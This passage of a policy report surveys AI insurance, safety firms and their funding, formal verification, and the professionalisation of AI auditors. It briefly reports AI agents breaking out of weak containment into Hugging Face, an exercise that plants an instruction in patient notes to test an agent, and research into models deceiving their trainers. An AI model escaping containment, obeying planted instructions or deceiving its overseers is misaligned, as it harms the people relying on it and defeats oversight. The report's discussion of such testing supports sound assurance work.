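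The nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk well. Trout reports that in the 1970s they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. He also partly credits them for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. But the federal regulator and the industry's own inspection body also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and the figures do not separate the insurers' effect from theirs.

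Cyber insurance is a closer parallel to AI insurance, and its record is worse. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate or set the price by factors such as a customer's revenue, and only the more sophisticated ones considered the customer's security. In a 2025 study of the market, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. They also argued that insurers may have helped finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransom payments.

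After an attack, some insurers' lawyers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written record of poor security could help somebody sue. This lowered the insurer's costs but left the customer less able to prevent the next attack.

Cyber insurers have since improved. Trout points out that they now scan customers' systems continuously and widely require a few proven controls, such as a second login step. These improvements took more than 20 years and depended on finding controls that stay useful as attacks change. AI insurers have few such controls so far. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports a finding that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents.

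### The case for compulsory insurance

In the AI Frontiers essay, Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Weil is a fellow of LawAI, which republished the essay, but the proposal is his own. The insurer would do the work that other proposals assign to an independent verification organisation. It could employ the same specialists or hire an outside evaluator. Either way, they would answer to a company that loses money if their assessment is wrong.

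Weil also thinks this would require less of government. Officials would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, as state regulators already do for other kinds of insurance, but they would not have to decide which models are safe. A certified developer would get no protection from lawsuits by injured people.

Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before anything goes wrong, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer offers the model. They would charge more when they could not judge the risk, so developers could save money by being open. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment.

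Weil accepts that the premium would not reflect the worst catastrophes, for the reason the table shows. He wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks they do not price. He argues that many precautions against ordinary losses also help against extreme ones. For instance, the weak containment that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026 could allow far more harm with a more dangerous model. His argument is plausible for security and monitoring, but less so for a safeguard whose only purpose is to stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon.

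The proposal also leaves officials with a harder job than Weil suggests. To set the minimum cover, they would need some idea of how much damage a frontier model could do. They would also need to notice if insurers were charging too little for rare events, because the mistake might not show up in claims for decades.

Allen replies that the two systems can work together. An insurer that relies on a licensed verifier still has its own money at stake, and the verifier gives it information it cannot easily get from the customer. Weil would let insurers hire outside evaluators, so Weil and Allen disagree mostly about who chooses the verifier and whether its approval should help the developer in court.

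### Thin data and shared failures

Insurers have little history of AI losses to work from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI barely appear. The known losses also vary widely. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion.

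Weil and Trout both answer that insurers have covered new technologies before, including satellites and reactors, without waiting for a loss history. Trout adds that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a reactor. Testing could make up for a missing loss history when failures are common, but for rare failures an insurer would need millions of clean trials, just as an auditor would. AI is also changing quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may be of little use in predicting next year's.

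A harder problem is that many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors like the hospital's supplier, each with a 2% chance of a $50 million loss in a given year, and collects $1.3 billion in annual premiums. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 a year, costing $1 billion, and will rarely see more than 33, which would cost $1.65 billion. Now suppose all the vendors use the same underlying model, and the only danger is a fault in that model that would hit them all together. The average annual loss is still $1 billion, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and owes $50 billion in the other.

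The market is closer to the second case than insurers would like, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of an upstream model provider for now. That would protect the insurers, but the hospital's supplier would lose its cover for a fault it can do almost nothing to prevent.

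The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about the difficulty of insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming. Their argument is stronger for a case in which an AI system invents a refund policy than for a fault that affects thousands of companies.

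### Who would pay for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For anything larger, they sketch a system like the one for nuclear accidents. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, a fund paid for by the AI industry would cover the next tens of billions, and the government would back both.

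In the earlier example, increasing the cover from $500 million to $20 billion would raise the developers' share of the catastrophe's cost from 0.5% to 20%. It would also give developers a reason to watch one another, because each would owe money after a rival's accident. But the American nuclear scheme spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A disaster that frightened investors away from AI could leave all of them short of money when the contributions fell due.

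Other proposals would raise the money from investors or the government. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Because the money is already set aside, victims could be compensated even if the developer failed. Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover the uninsurable risks and charge developers according to how much risk they create. Participation would be compulsory above a certain amount of training compute. This would draw on the government's much larger resources, but officials would have to price the risk themselves, which Weil hoped to spare them.

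### Insurance without clear liability

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder owes somebody money. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore told California's advisers, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance probably would not work without liability. According to Noema, negligence law makes AI developers liable only for omitting well-established precautions, and few exist for frontier AI. Developers' contracts also shift the risk to their customers. For example, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months.

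If courts made the hospital's supplier pay for only one in ten of the losses in the first example, the premium would fall from $1.3 million to $130,000, although patients would suffer just as much harm. Halving the risk would then save the supplier $65,000 a year instead of $650,000. The insurer might also find good lawyers a cheaper way to reduce its costs than safer software. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer.

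Trout's remedy is a no-fault rule for certain catastrophes, which would make a developer pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Insurers would then have reason to shift their attention from case law to the technology. American states made a similar change for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 as machinery improved and insurers' engineers inspected factories. For AI, a no-fault rule would also increase the claims that insurers expect to pay, and they already sell the largest developers less cover than those companies want.

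## Safety firms and non-profits and who finances them

Auditors, certifiers and insurers need ways to find faults in AI systems, and their clients need ways to fix them. Start-ups, large technology companies and non-profits supply both. Some protect ordinary businesses from hackers, while others study whether frontier models deceive the people who train them, which is work with far fewer paying customers.

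### What these organisations sell

RunSybil, an American start-up, does red-teaming with AI agents that automatically attack a customer's software to find weaknesses a criminal could use. Any business with software to protect is a possible customer. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, reported that the company had raised $40 million in a round led by the investment firm Khosla Ventures, which also included a fund run by Anthropic and Menlo Ventures.

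FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tests AI models, sometimes before their release. Its clients can include frontier developers, governments and standards bodies. According to its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, it charges commercial developers market rates where practical, so that its donors do not subsidise them. It also limits income from these developers to 10% of its yearly revenue. FAR.AI often signs confidentiality agreements that stop it from discussing what it found in an unreleased model, but it refuses any contract that would limit what it can say about public ones.

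Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, also does interpretability work (studying a model's inner workings) for paying customers. For Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, it trained small programs that detect personal data in messages by recognising patterns of activity inside a language model. This can be cheaper than having a second large model read every message. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026.

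Agent security firms try to stop attackers from taking control of a customer's AI. Lakera, founded in Zurich, sells a filter that checks the text going into and out of an AI system for hidden instructions. Its customers include the file-storage company Dropbox. Lakera raised $20 million in 2024, and the security company Check Point agreed to buy it the following year.

Compliance firms sell software that tracks rules and paperwork. Credo AI, whose customers include Mastercard, helps a company list its AI systems, identify the laws and standards that apply to each, and collect the evidence an auditor will ask for. It had raised about $41 million by mid-2024. Such software is less useful if the measurements it recommends are faulty. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause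 harm.

Formal verification firms prove mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Theorem, a San Francisco company, has customers in AI research, chip design and computing on graphics processors, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. It had four employees when it raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures.

### From mathematical proof to a service

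Formal verification is decades old, but few companies could afford it. VentureBeat reports that engineers often had to write eight lines of proof for every line of code. Jason Gross, a founder of Theorem, previously worked on verified code that now helps protect web traffic, and he estimates that the project took 15 person-years.

AI has greatly reduced that labour. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and Theorem describe how Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are free packages of code that other programs reuse.

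The team started from fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because the number of different files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The team therefore restated the property each test checked as a mathematical claim that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error, for every input below 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a small program at the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked each step. Nobody has to trust Claude, because a mistake in a proof would make the check fail.

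People do have to trust the claim itself and the model of the computer behind it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specific ways into the libraries, for programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors. Claude could not prove some of its targets, and it had to repair bugs in others first. A proof that a library never crashes also does not show that its output is correct. If the hospital's record-summarising agent used one of these libraries to open patients' files, the agent could still leave out an allergy even if the library worked perfectly.

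One of Theorem's clients had a 1,500-page specification and an old program that leaked memory and crashed. Theorem condensed the specification into a few hundred lines that a computer could run, used AI to write 16,000 lines of new code, and automatically checked that the code behaved as the condensed specification required. The new program was designed to run 100 times faster than the old one, and the client put it into use without anyone reading the code by hand.

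The few hundred lines were the part that most needed human judgement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this, but the Anthropic project supports their argument. The project's team could take its claims from existing fuzz tests, though most of what people want from an AI system has no such test.

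Pramaana Labs is trying to extend the method to AI systems' answers. Its product checks each answer against the rules of a field and withholds any it cannot prove correct, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). The company is starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance. Tax is a sensible place to begin because tax law consists largely of written rules. Diagnosis is harder, because a computer could prove that a summary includes every allergy in a structured list, but not that it correctly interprets a nurse's note about a rash after penicillin.

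It is also unclear who would pay to verify open-source software. Thousands of companies may use a library, but its maintainers are often volunteers, and each company would rather let another one pay. Anthropic had its own reasons to do the work, since the results also advertise Claude. A small firm like Theorem can't rely on such projects for income, and the developer of a model good enough to write the proofs might start selling the same service.

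### How large the sector is

The most detailed official count of the sector comes from Britain. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the technology ministry, DSIT, estimated that the sector had 524 firms, which employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of value added, roughly their sales minus what they bought from other businesses.

"Assurance firm" had a broad meaning in this study. It covered firms that offered advice, training or help with procedures as well as firms that made tools for testing AI systems, and many of them mainly did something else:

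| Type of firm | Number | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | Building AI, with assurance alongside it |
| Diversified firms | 182 | Other services, with assurance as one of them |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | Assurance |
| In-house adopters | 33 | Using AI and checking it themselves |

The specialised companies accounted for only £360 million of the £1.01 billion. AI developers were the largest group, but members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance from a profit-seeking developer alone. The count left out universities and non-profits, so an organisation like METR would not appear in it. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people in Britain could independently examine a frontier model.

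DSIT also found that most buyers wanted to protect their reputations and might not appreciate the other risks that assurance could reduce. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with compliance audits but only 35% with red-teaming.

The number of specialised companies seems to be growing fast. An official study in 2023 found only 17, although some of the rise to 84 may be due to a more thorough search.

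The forecasts are much less certain. In 2024, DSIT projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, which works out at about 18% a year. Ten months later, the UK government's roadmap raised the figure to £18.8 billion if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. This would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The higher figure is best read as an estimate of what might happen if businesses adopt AI much faster, since growth at the past rate would produce only about a third of it.

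Both numbers depend on how much AI British businesses buy. The 2024 study cited a prediction that the UK's AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035, which is more than a quarter of the country's current national income. It put the global AI industry at about $184 billion in 2024. If that prediction is far too high, the forecast for assurance could be too.

The roadmap reused the 2024 estimates of the sector's size and added that 161 of the firms were based in the UK. Evidence from 2026 is mostly about investment, such as the funding rounds raised by Goodfire, RunSybil and Pramaana. These rounds show that investors expect the market to grow, but not how much customers are buying.

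### Whether safety should be a business

In 2026, people who work on AI safety debated in online forums whether the field should have more companies. Most of its best-known organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, are non-profits.

Supporters of safety companies argue first that investors have far more money to offer than philanthropists. By one estimate, investors put about $190 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025. One start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest funders of AI safety give away in a year. Philanthropic money also comes from few donors. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 ended a fund that had given about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months.

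Total AI investment overstates the money available to safety companies, because hardly any of it is meant for them. A non-profit would find it very hard to match the $150 million Goodfire raised, but the $6 million Theorem raised is less than AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, had received in donations by January 2026. Investors will put much more money into safety work that could have thousands of customers than into work with only a few.

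Supporters also argue that companies learn faster than non-profits. A business soon finds out if nobody wants its product, while a non-profit can spend years on the wrong problem as long as it persuades its funders. Companies are also close to where people use AI. Shops and payment processors catch card fraud, just as banks do, and the hospital's supplier could similarly add its own checks to those of the developer whose model it uses. A firm selling such checks would see attacks that a research institute never hears about.

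This argument works well for agent security. A supplier notices when an attacker takes over its agent, and it can compare the number of successful attacks before and after it buys a filter. Sales are a poorer guide when the buyer cannot tell whether the product works. For example, a compliance tool that produces impressive reports may outsell one that finds embarrassing faults.

Critics reply that customers mostly pay to solve their own problems, and the worst risks from AI fall largely on other people. In the earlier insurance example, the safeguard against catastrophe would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year. But the hospital's supplier has only $10 million to lose, so the safeguard would save it at most $5,000 a year. Frontier developers could lose far more, but there are only a handful of them, and they can build many safeguards themselves.

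Supporters can point to companies that became willing to spend on safety once harm became expensive. For example, xAI tightened the limits on its Grok image generator in January 2026, after the tool produced sexualised pictures of real people and several governments started investigating. But such cases are a reason to expect spending only on harms that have already happened, because a catastrophe that has never occurred leads to no lawsuits and very few sales for safety firms.

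Critics also object that companies drift from their original purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, created a for-profit arm in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Anthropic started as a safety company and now helps advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The critics think this drift happens through small decisions that each seem reasonable to the people making them.

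Defenders answer that a few cases do not establish a pattern, and that Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when a $200 million Pentagon contract was at stake. Both of the critics' main examples are frontier developers, which need billions of dollars of computing power. A firm that sells a filter is under less financial pressure, though it may still build whatever its largest customer asks for. Non-profits can also drift towards topics that funders like or that lead to prestigious publications.

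The hardest objection to settle is that safety products may speed up AI development. Some critics think AI's mistakes usefully slow its development, and they expect developers to respond to better safety methods by moving faster at the same level of risk. Others reply that developers are racing for money and national advantage, and would not slow down for lack of safety research. For Theorem's client, for example, automatic checking made a new program more trustworthy, but it also let the company use 16,000 lines of AI-written code that no person had read. If every company did this, software might contain fewer bugs while people understood less of it. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how good the specifications are.

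The case for selling safety is strongest when the buyer suffers the harm and can tell whether the product works. Research on rare catastrophes, or on whether frontier developers' claims are true, mostly needs other funding.

### Venture capital

Venture investors buy a share of a young company and hope to sell it later for many times what they paid. They expect most of their companies to fail, so each one must have a chance of becoming very large.

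Suppose investors pay $40 million for a fifth of a company, which values it at $200 million, and they hope to make ten times their money. The company would have to be worth $2 billion, which requires yearly sales of $200 million if buyers value such companies at ten times their sales. A firm that protects ordinary businesses could conceivably reach that with 4,000 customers paying $50,000 a year each. If a company's only customers were six frontier developers, each would have to pay about $33 million a year.

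Investors also need a way to sell their shares, which often means selling the whole company. Check Point's purchase of Lakera probably helped Lakera's products reach more customers, because Check Point already sells security products to many businesses. OpenAI's agreement in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses, was more awkward because customers use the software to test models from many developers, one of which would own it. Donors to a non-profit have no shares to sell, so they have less reason to push it into such a deal.

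### Philanthropy

Donations can pay for work that no customer wants, including work that might embarrass a potential customer. They suit public research, early versions of standards, and examinations of companies that would not pay to be examined.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies how to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal. Its co-founder, Brundage, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that will help run a few pilot audits but does not want to become a large auditor. Its staff helped write AEF-1, the independence standard that Bak-Coleman criticised, which Brundage calls an early "bronze" version of what the field needs. One of his colleagues has published BenchRisk, a method for grading the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to judge a developer's internal tests without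 revealing what they contain.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, towards a goal of $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The full budget comes to about $460,000 per employee per year, covering salaries and all other costs. At that rate, the $7.5 million would fund a full team for about 14 months.

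AVERI accepts credits for free use of frontier developers' models but no cash from the developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview. Brundage says Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits. Credits are less tempting than cash because they cannot pay salaries, but they can still be valuable. Those that METR used at OpenAI were worth about $400,000. Some current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated to AVERI, but no executives have.

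AVERI's other donors include AIUC and Fathom, which would both benefit if audits became common. No donor provides most of the money, which limits any one donor's influence, but several of them already favour more auditing, and that is relevant when judging AVERI's work.

Other non-profits rely much more on a single donor. Epoch AI researches trends in AI, and its *Our funding* lists a gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. Two smaller grants from the same funder earlier that year bring the total to about $26 million. One large donor can support years of research without the need for sales, but Epoch would have trouble replacing the money if the donor's priorities changed.

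### Public grants

Governments can pay for research that benefits everyone but neither investors nor customers will fund. The UK government has set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI. Its first round was due to open in spring 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. The sum is about 1% of the value that the British assurance sector added in 2024, so it could pay for a few dozen experiments but could not keep many firms in business.

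AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million by February 2026 and had chosen its first 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Funding research through a public body makes it harder for a company to pick friendly researchers, as long as the public body decides who gets funded.

Grants are slow to arrive because officials have to design a programme, advertise it, judge the applications and pay out the money. By then, the models the applicants wanted to study may be out of date. Grants also usually end after a fixed period. A university can then move its researchers to another project, but a start-up with no customers may have to close.

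### Incubators

Incubators help founders at the beginning, usually with a little money, advice and introductions to investors. Theorem went through Y Combinator, a Californian programme that typically invests $500,000 in each start-up, before raising its $6 million.

Non-profits can begin inside a larger organisation that handles their payroll and legal work. METR started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and Apollo Research began under the sponsorship of Rethink Priorities. Within about three years of METR becoming independent and Apollo launching, both had agreements to place assessors inside OpenAI. Incubation is inexpensive given what these organisations later became, though their founders might have succeeded without it. It also provides no income once the early support ends.

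### Levies

A levy, a compulsory charge on every company in an industry, can fund shared work year after year. For instance, a 0.1% levy on developers' combined annual sales of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, about 13 times what AVERI had raised at its launch.

British gambling shows why governments sometimes replace donations with a levy. Betting companies used to contribute voluntarily to research and treatment for gambling addiction, and some gave as little as £1 a year. In April 2025 the government introduced a compulsory levy of up to 1.1% of what companies win from gamblers, which it expected to raise about £100 million a year. Public bodies now decide how to spend the money.

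Frontier developers pay no comparable levy to fund safety work. Creating one would require a law that defines which companies owe money. A charge on computing power would cover a developer that uses its most dangerous models only in-house, which a charge on sales could miss.

### Prizes

A sponsor pays a prize only for success, so it does not have to predict which team will do best. The American defence research agency DARPA used prizes to encourage AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The winning team received $4 million.

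The contest worked well partly because the judges knew where most of the flaws were. A prize for proving that a frontier model will never deceive its developer would be much harder to award, because no judge could check the answer. Small teams also need money before they can win, so DARPA paid $2 million to each of the seven finalists.

### Purchase commitments

In a purchase commitment, a government or donor promises to buy a product that does not yet exist, provided that someone makes it to an agreed standard. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Drug companies expanded production, and more than 150 million children had received the vaccines by 2020. The vaccines were already close to completion when the commitment began, so this case is stronger evidence that purchase commitments increase supply than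 that they encourage invention.

A government could promise to buy 20 AI audits at AAL-2 each year for five years. At $1 million each, these would cost $100 million, and audit firms could hire people knowing there would be work for them. The government would also be a customer for tests of rare catastrophes, which private buyers have little reason to pay for.

Britain has considered a milder use of its buying power. In 2024 DSIT planned to add AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment of how a company manages AI, to government purchasing rules. This would encourage suppliers to examine their own procedures, but they could complete the self-assessment without hiring an outside assessor.

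A government making a larger commitment would need to describe precisely what it was buying. The vaccine buyers could specify which strains of bacteria a vaccine had to protect against. A government that promised to buy AI audits without saying what each one had to examine would probably receive the cheapest audits that met the contract.

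## Building a profession of AI auditors and evaluators

A government that promised to buy 20 AI audits a year would need about 53 people working full-time to carry them out, if each audit took eight people four months. A large country could probably find that many, but METR and Apollo Research have each assigned a team of only six to work inside a frontier developer.

### What an audit team has to know

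Checking the hospital's record-summarising agent takes several kinds of knowledge. Someone who understands machine learning checks whether the test records were in the model's training data, which would inflate its score. A security specialist hides an instruction in a patient's notes to see whether the agent obeys it. Someone trained in audit decides which company records to sample and keeps enough evidence for another auditor to repeat the work. A lawyer works out which rules on medical devices and patient data apply. A clinician grades the errors by severity, because omitting a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, while omitting a childhood ear infection rarely matters.

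Few people can do all of this, so firms have to build teams. The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied the skills of AI auditors. They found that all auditors need to know about risks and how to reduce them, the relevant law and ethics, and the sector they work in. People who audit a company's governance depend more on skills such as leadership, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

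The study also concluded that auditors must be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society, which would be hard to examine. Two competent auditors could agree on the agent's error rate but disagree about whether doctors who rely on its summaries will stop reading the full record.

### Jobs, ways in and shortages

Evaluators mostly come from machine-learning research or software engineering. Many red-teamers learned to attack systems by breaking into ordinary software to find weaknesses for clients, and some auditors moved into AI from financial or IT audit. Safety engineers build protections, such as a check that holds back any patient summary that omits an allergy. They usually work for the developer, so someone else has to review their work.

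Accreditation assessors, such as those from UKAS, need to know enough about both auditing and AI to notice what a certifier's auditors have missed. UKAS accredited its first certifier of AI management systems only about a year ago, so few people can have much experience of this job.

Job titles don't reliably show what work a person does. SFIA, an international framework for describing digital skills, lists titles such as "AI auditor" and "AI assurance manager" and warns that titles alone do not define accountability. A hospital that hires an AI assurance manager might get anyone from a weekly tester of models to someone who has never tested one.

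There is no standard way into these jobs. techUK describes practitioners as largely piecing the work together themselves. Its paper on the responsible AI profession found that their varied backgrounds help them with difficult problems but make it harder to create a single profession. British assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and teach little that an auditor can use.

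Some certificates for AI auditors exist. *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by ICAEW, the main institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes a practitioner who regards certification as a lead auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 as a sign of credibility. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched an AI audit certificate in 2025 for people who already hold an audit qualification. These certificates may show that someone can audit a company's procedures, but not that they can get a dangerous answer out of a model with strong safeguards.

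The evidence of a shortage comes mainly from employers. Assurance firms, particularly small ones, told the UK government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that 35% of members surveyed by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, called AI the biggest skills gap. But the question was about AI skills in general, and none of these sources gives a number for unfilled assurance jobs. Pay probably contributes to the shortage of people who evaluate frontier models. In 2025, AISI advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while frontier developers offered several hundred thousand dollars for similar work.

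Demand for AI auditors is likely to grow. Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Illinois now requires major frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit.

### Why Britain began with individuals

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance:

- Certifying or registering individuals would show that a person has the necessary skills.
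- Certifying processes would put a quality mark on a particular method, such as a test for bias.
- Accrediting firms would confirm that a company is competent, impartial and consistent.

A hospital looking for an auditor could then check a person's name on a register, look for the mark on a test method, or choose from a list of approved firms.

The government thought it was too early to rely on certified processes. Many of the standards for testing AI are new and few firms use them, so a quality mark could give the false impression that experts agree on them. A certified method is also hard to change when a better one appears. The government pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost has put many companies off. Assurance firms combine methods differently for each client,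 so one audit might need several certificates.

The accreditation of firms had a similar problem. The firms do such different work that officials doubted they could write general requirements for all of them, and few suitable standards existed. The officials saw more promise in building on accredited management-system certification, which was already under way.

The remaining option was to focus on individuals. Professional bodies already existed to build on, and BCS had called for a register. People can also keep their qualification as they learn new methods, which suits a field that changes quickly. The government suggested starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than most other assurance work. It gave the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a general standard of competence for cybersecurity workers and describes the specialisms within the field.

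The government distinguished certification, which shows that someone has developed expertise in a subject, from registration, in which an industry authority judges the person's skills and experience against a professional standard. An authority that keeps a register can usually remove people from it.

Qualifications can make auditors more skilled, but they don't remove bad incentives. The pollution auditors in Gujarat probably knew how to measure smoke, but many filed false reports because the factories chose and paid them. The roadmap's list of barriers covers quality, skills, access to information and innovation, but not who pays the auditor.

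Agreeing on terms is another difficulty. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examined how AI assurance might become a profession. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the paper argued that organisations will have to create shared definitions and practices if market incentives are to professionalise the field in place of formal regulation. For example, a code that requires auditors to be "independent" will achieve little until they agree on what the word means.

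### What the British consortium has done so far

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to prepare for an AI assurance profession. The consortium has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

DSIT convened the consortium, and BCS leads it. Emma McGuigan chairs it, and Sharron Gunn, the chief executive of BCS, is vice-chair. The other core members are UKAS, BSI, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body where Groves works), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and two independent experts. techUK runs an advisory group for industry. According to techUK, BCS leads the work on professionalisation, while NPL and AISI lead the related work on measurement through a new Centre for AI Measurement.

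BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in its first year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance work requires
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- a statement of what information different kinds of assurance need from the client
- recommendations on data standards and on making British qualifications usable abroad
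- recommendations on how the profession should grow and gain formal recognition

BCS does not name a separate leader for each item. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the first three as under way, and the consortium does not appear to have published any of them by early December. It has until about June 2027 to finish them.

The Engineering Council reports that in a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. BCS, which used the results to call for professional registration, would be an obvious candidate to run a register. BSI and UKAS also earn fees from certification and accreditation, so several members of the consortium could gain from its recommendations.

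Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, said at a conference in September that professionalism sometimes means challenging something even when it is awkward. A junior auditor could cite a voluntary code when a client presses for a softer report. But an auditor who ignored the code could keep working, because Britain does not require AI auditors to register.

### California's register of auditors

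From 1 January 2029, California will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Newsom signed the bill, AB 1405, on the same day as SB 813, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI in order to comply with state law. An AI auditor is a person or firm that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party, so a company's in-house staff probably do not have to register. The hospital could also hire an unregistered firm to measure its agent's error rate, as long as no state law required the controls being tested. Auditors who work for free are not exempt. If METR checked whether Anthropic was following the safety framework that California requires it to publish, it would probably have to register.

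The law requires no exam or minimum experience. Auditors must list any certifications they hold, the California laws they audit against and the standards they use. They must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency must publish this information with a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement.

Each audit report must describe the faults found, suitable remedies and any important gaps in the auditor's access. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years. They also have duties of independence and competence:

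- They may not audit a client if a financial, business, employment or other tie would be likely to impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the client.
- Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the client while they work on its audit.
- Firms may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had a material role in what the audit covers.
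- The team must have the skills the audit requires.

Earlier versions of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans auditors from discussing a job with the client during an audit, but allows it the day after the audit ends. That ban is still stricter than AEF-1, a voluntary standard. METR reported on Anthropic under AEF-1 while one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic.

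Licensed accountants must also register, but they meet the independence and competence duties by following their profession's rules. The California Board of Accountancy receives complaints against them, though it knows much less about AI than about auditors.

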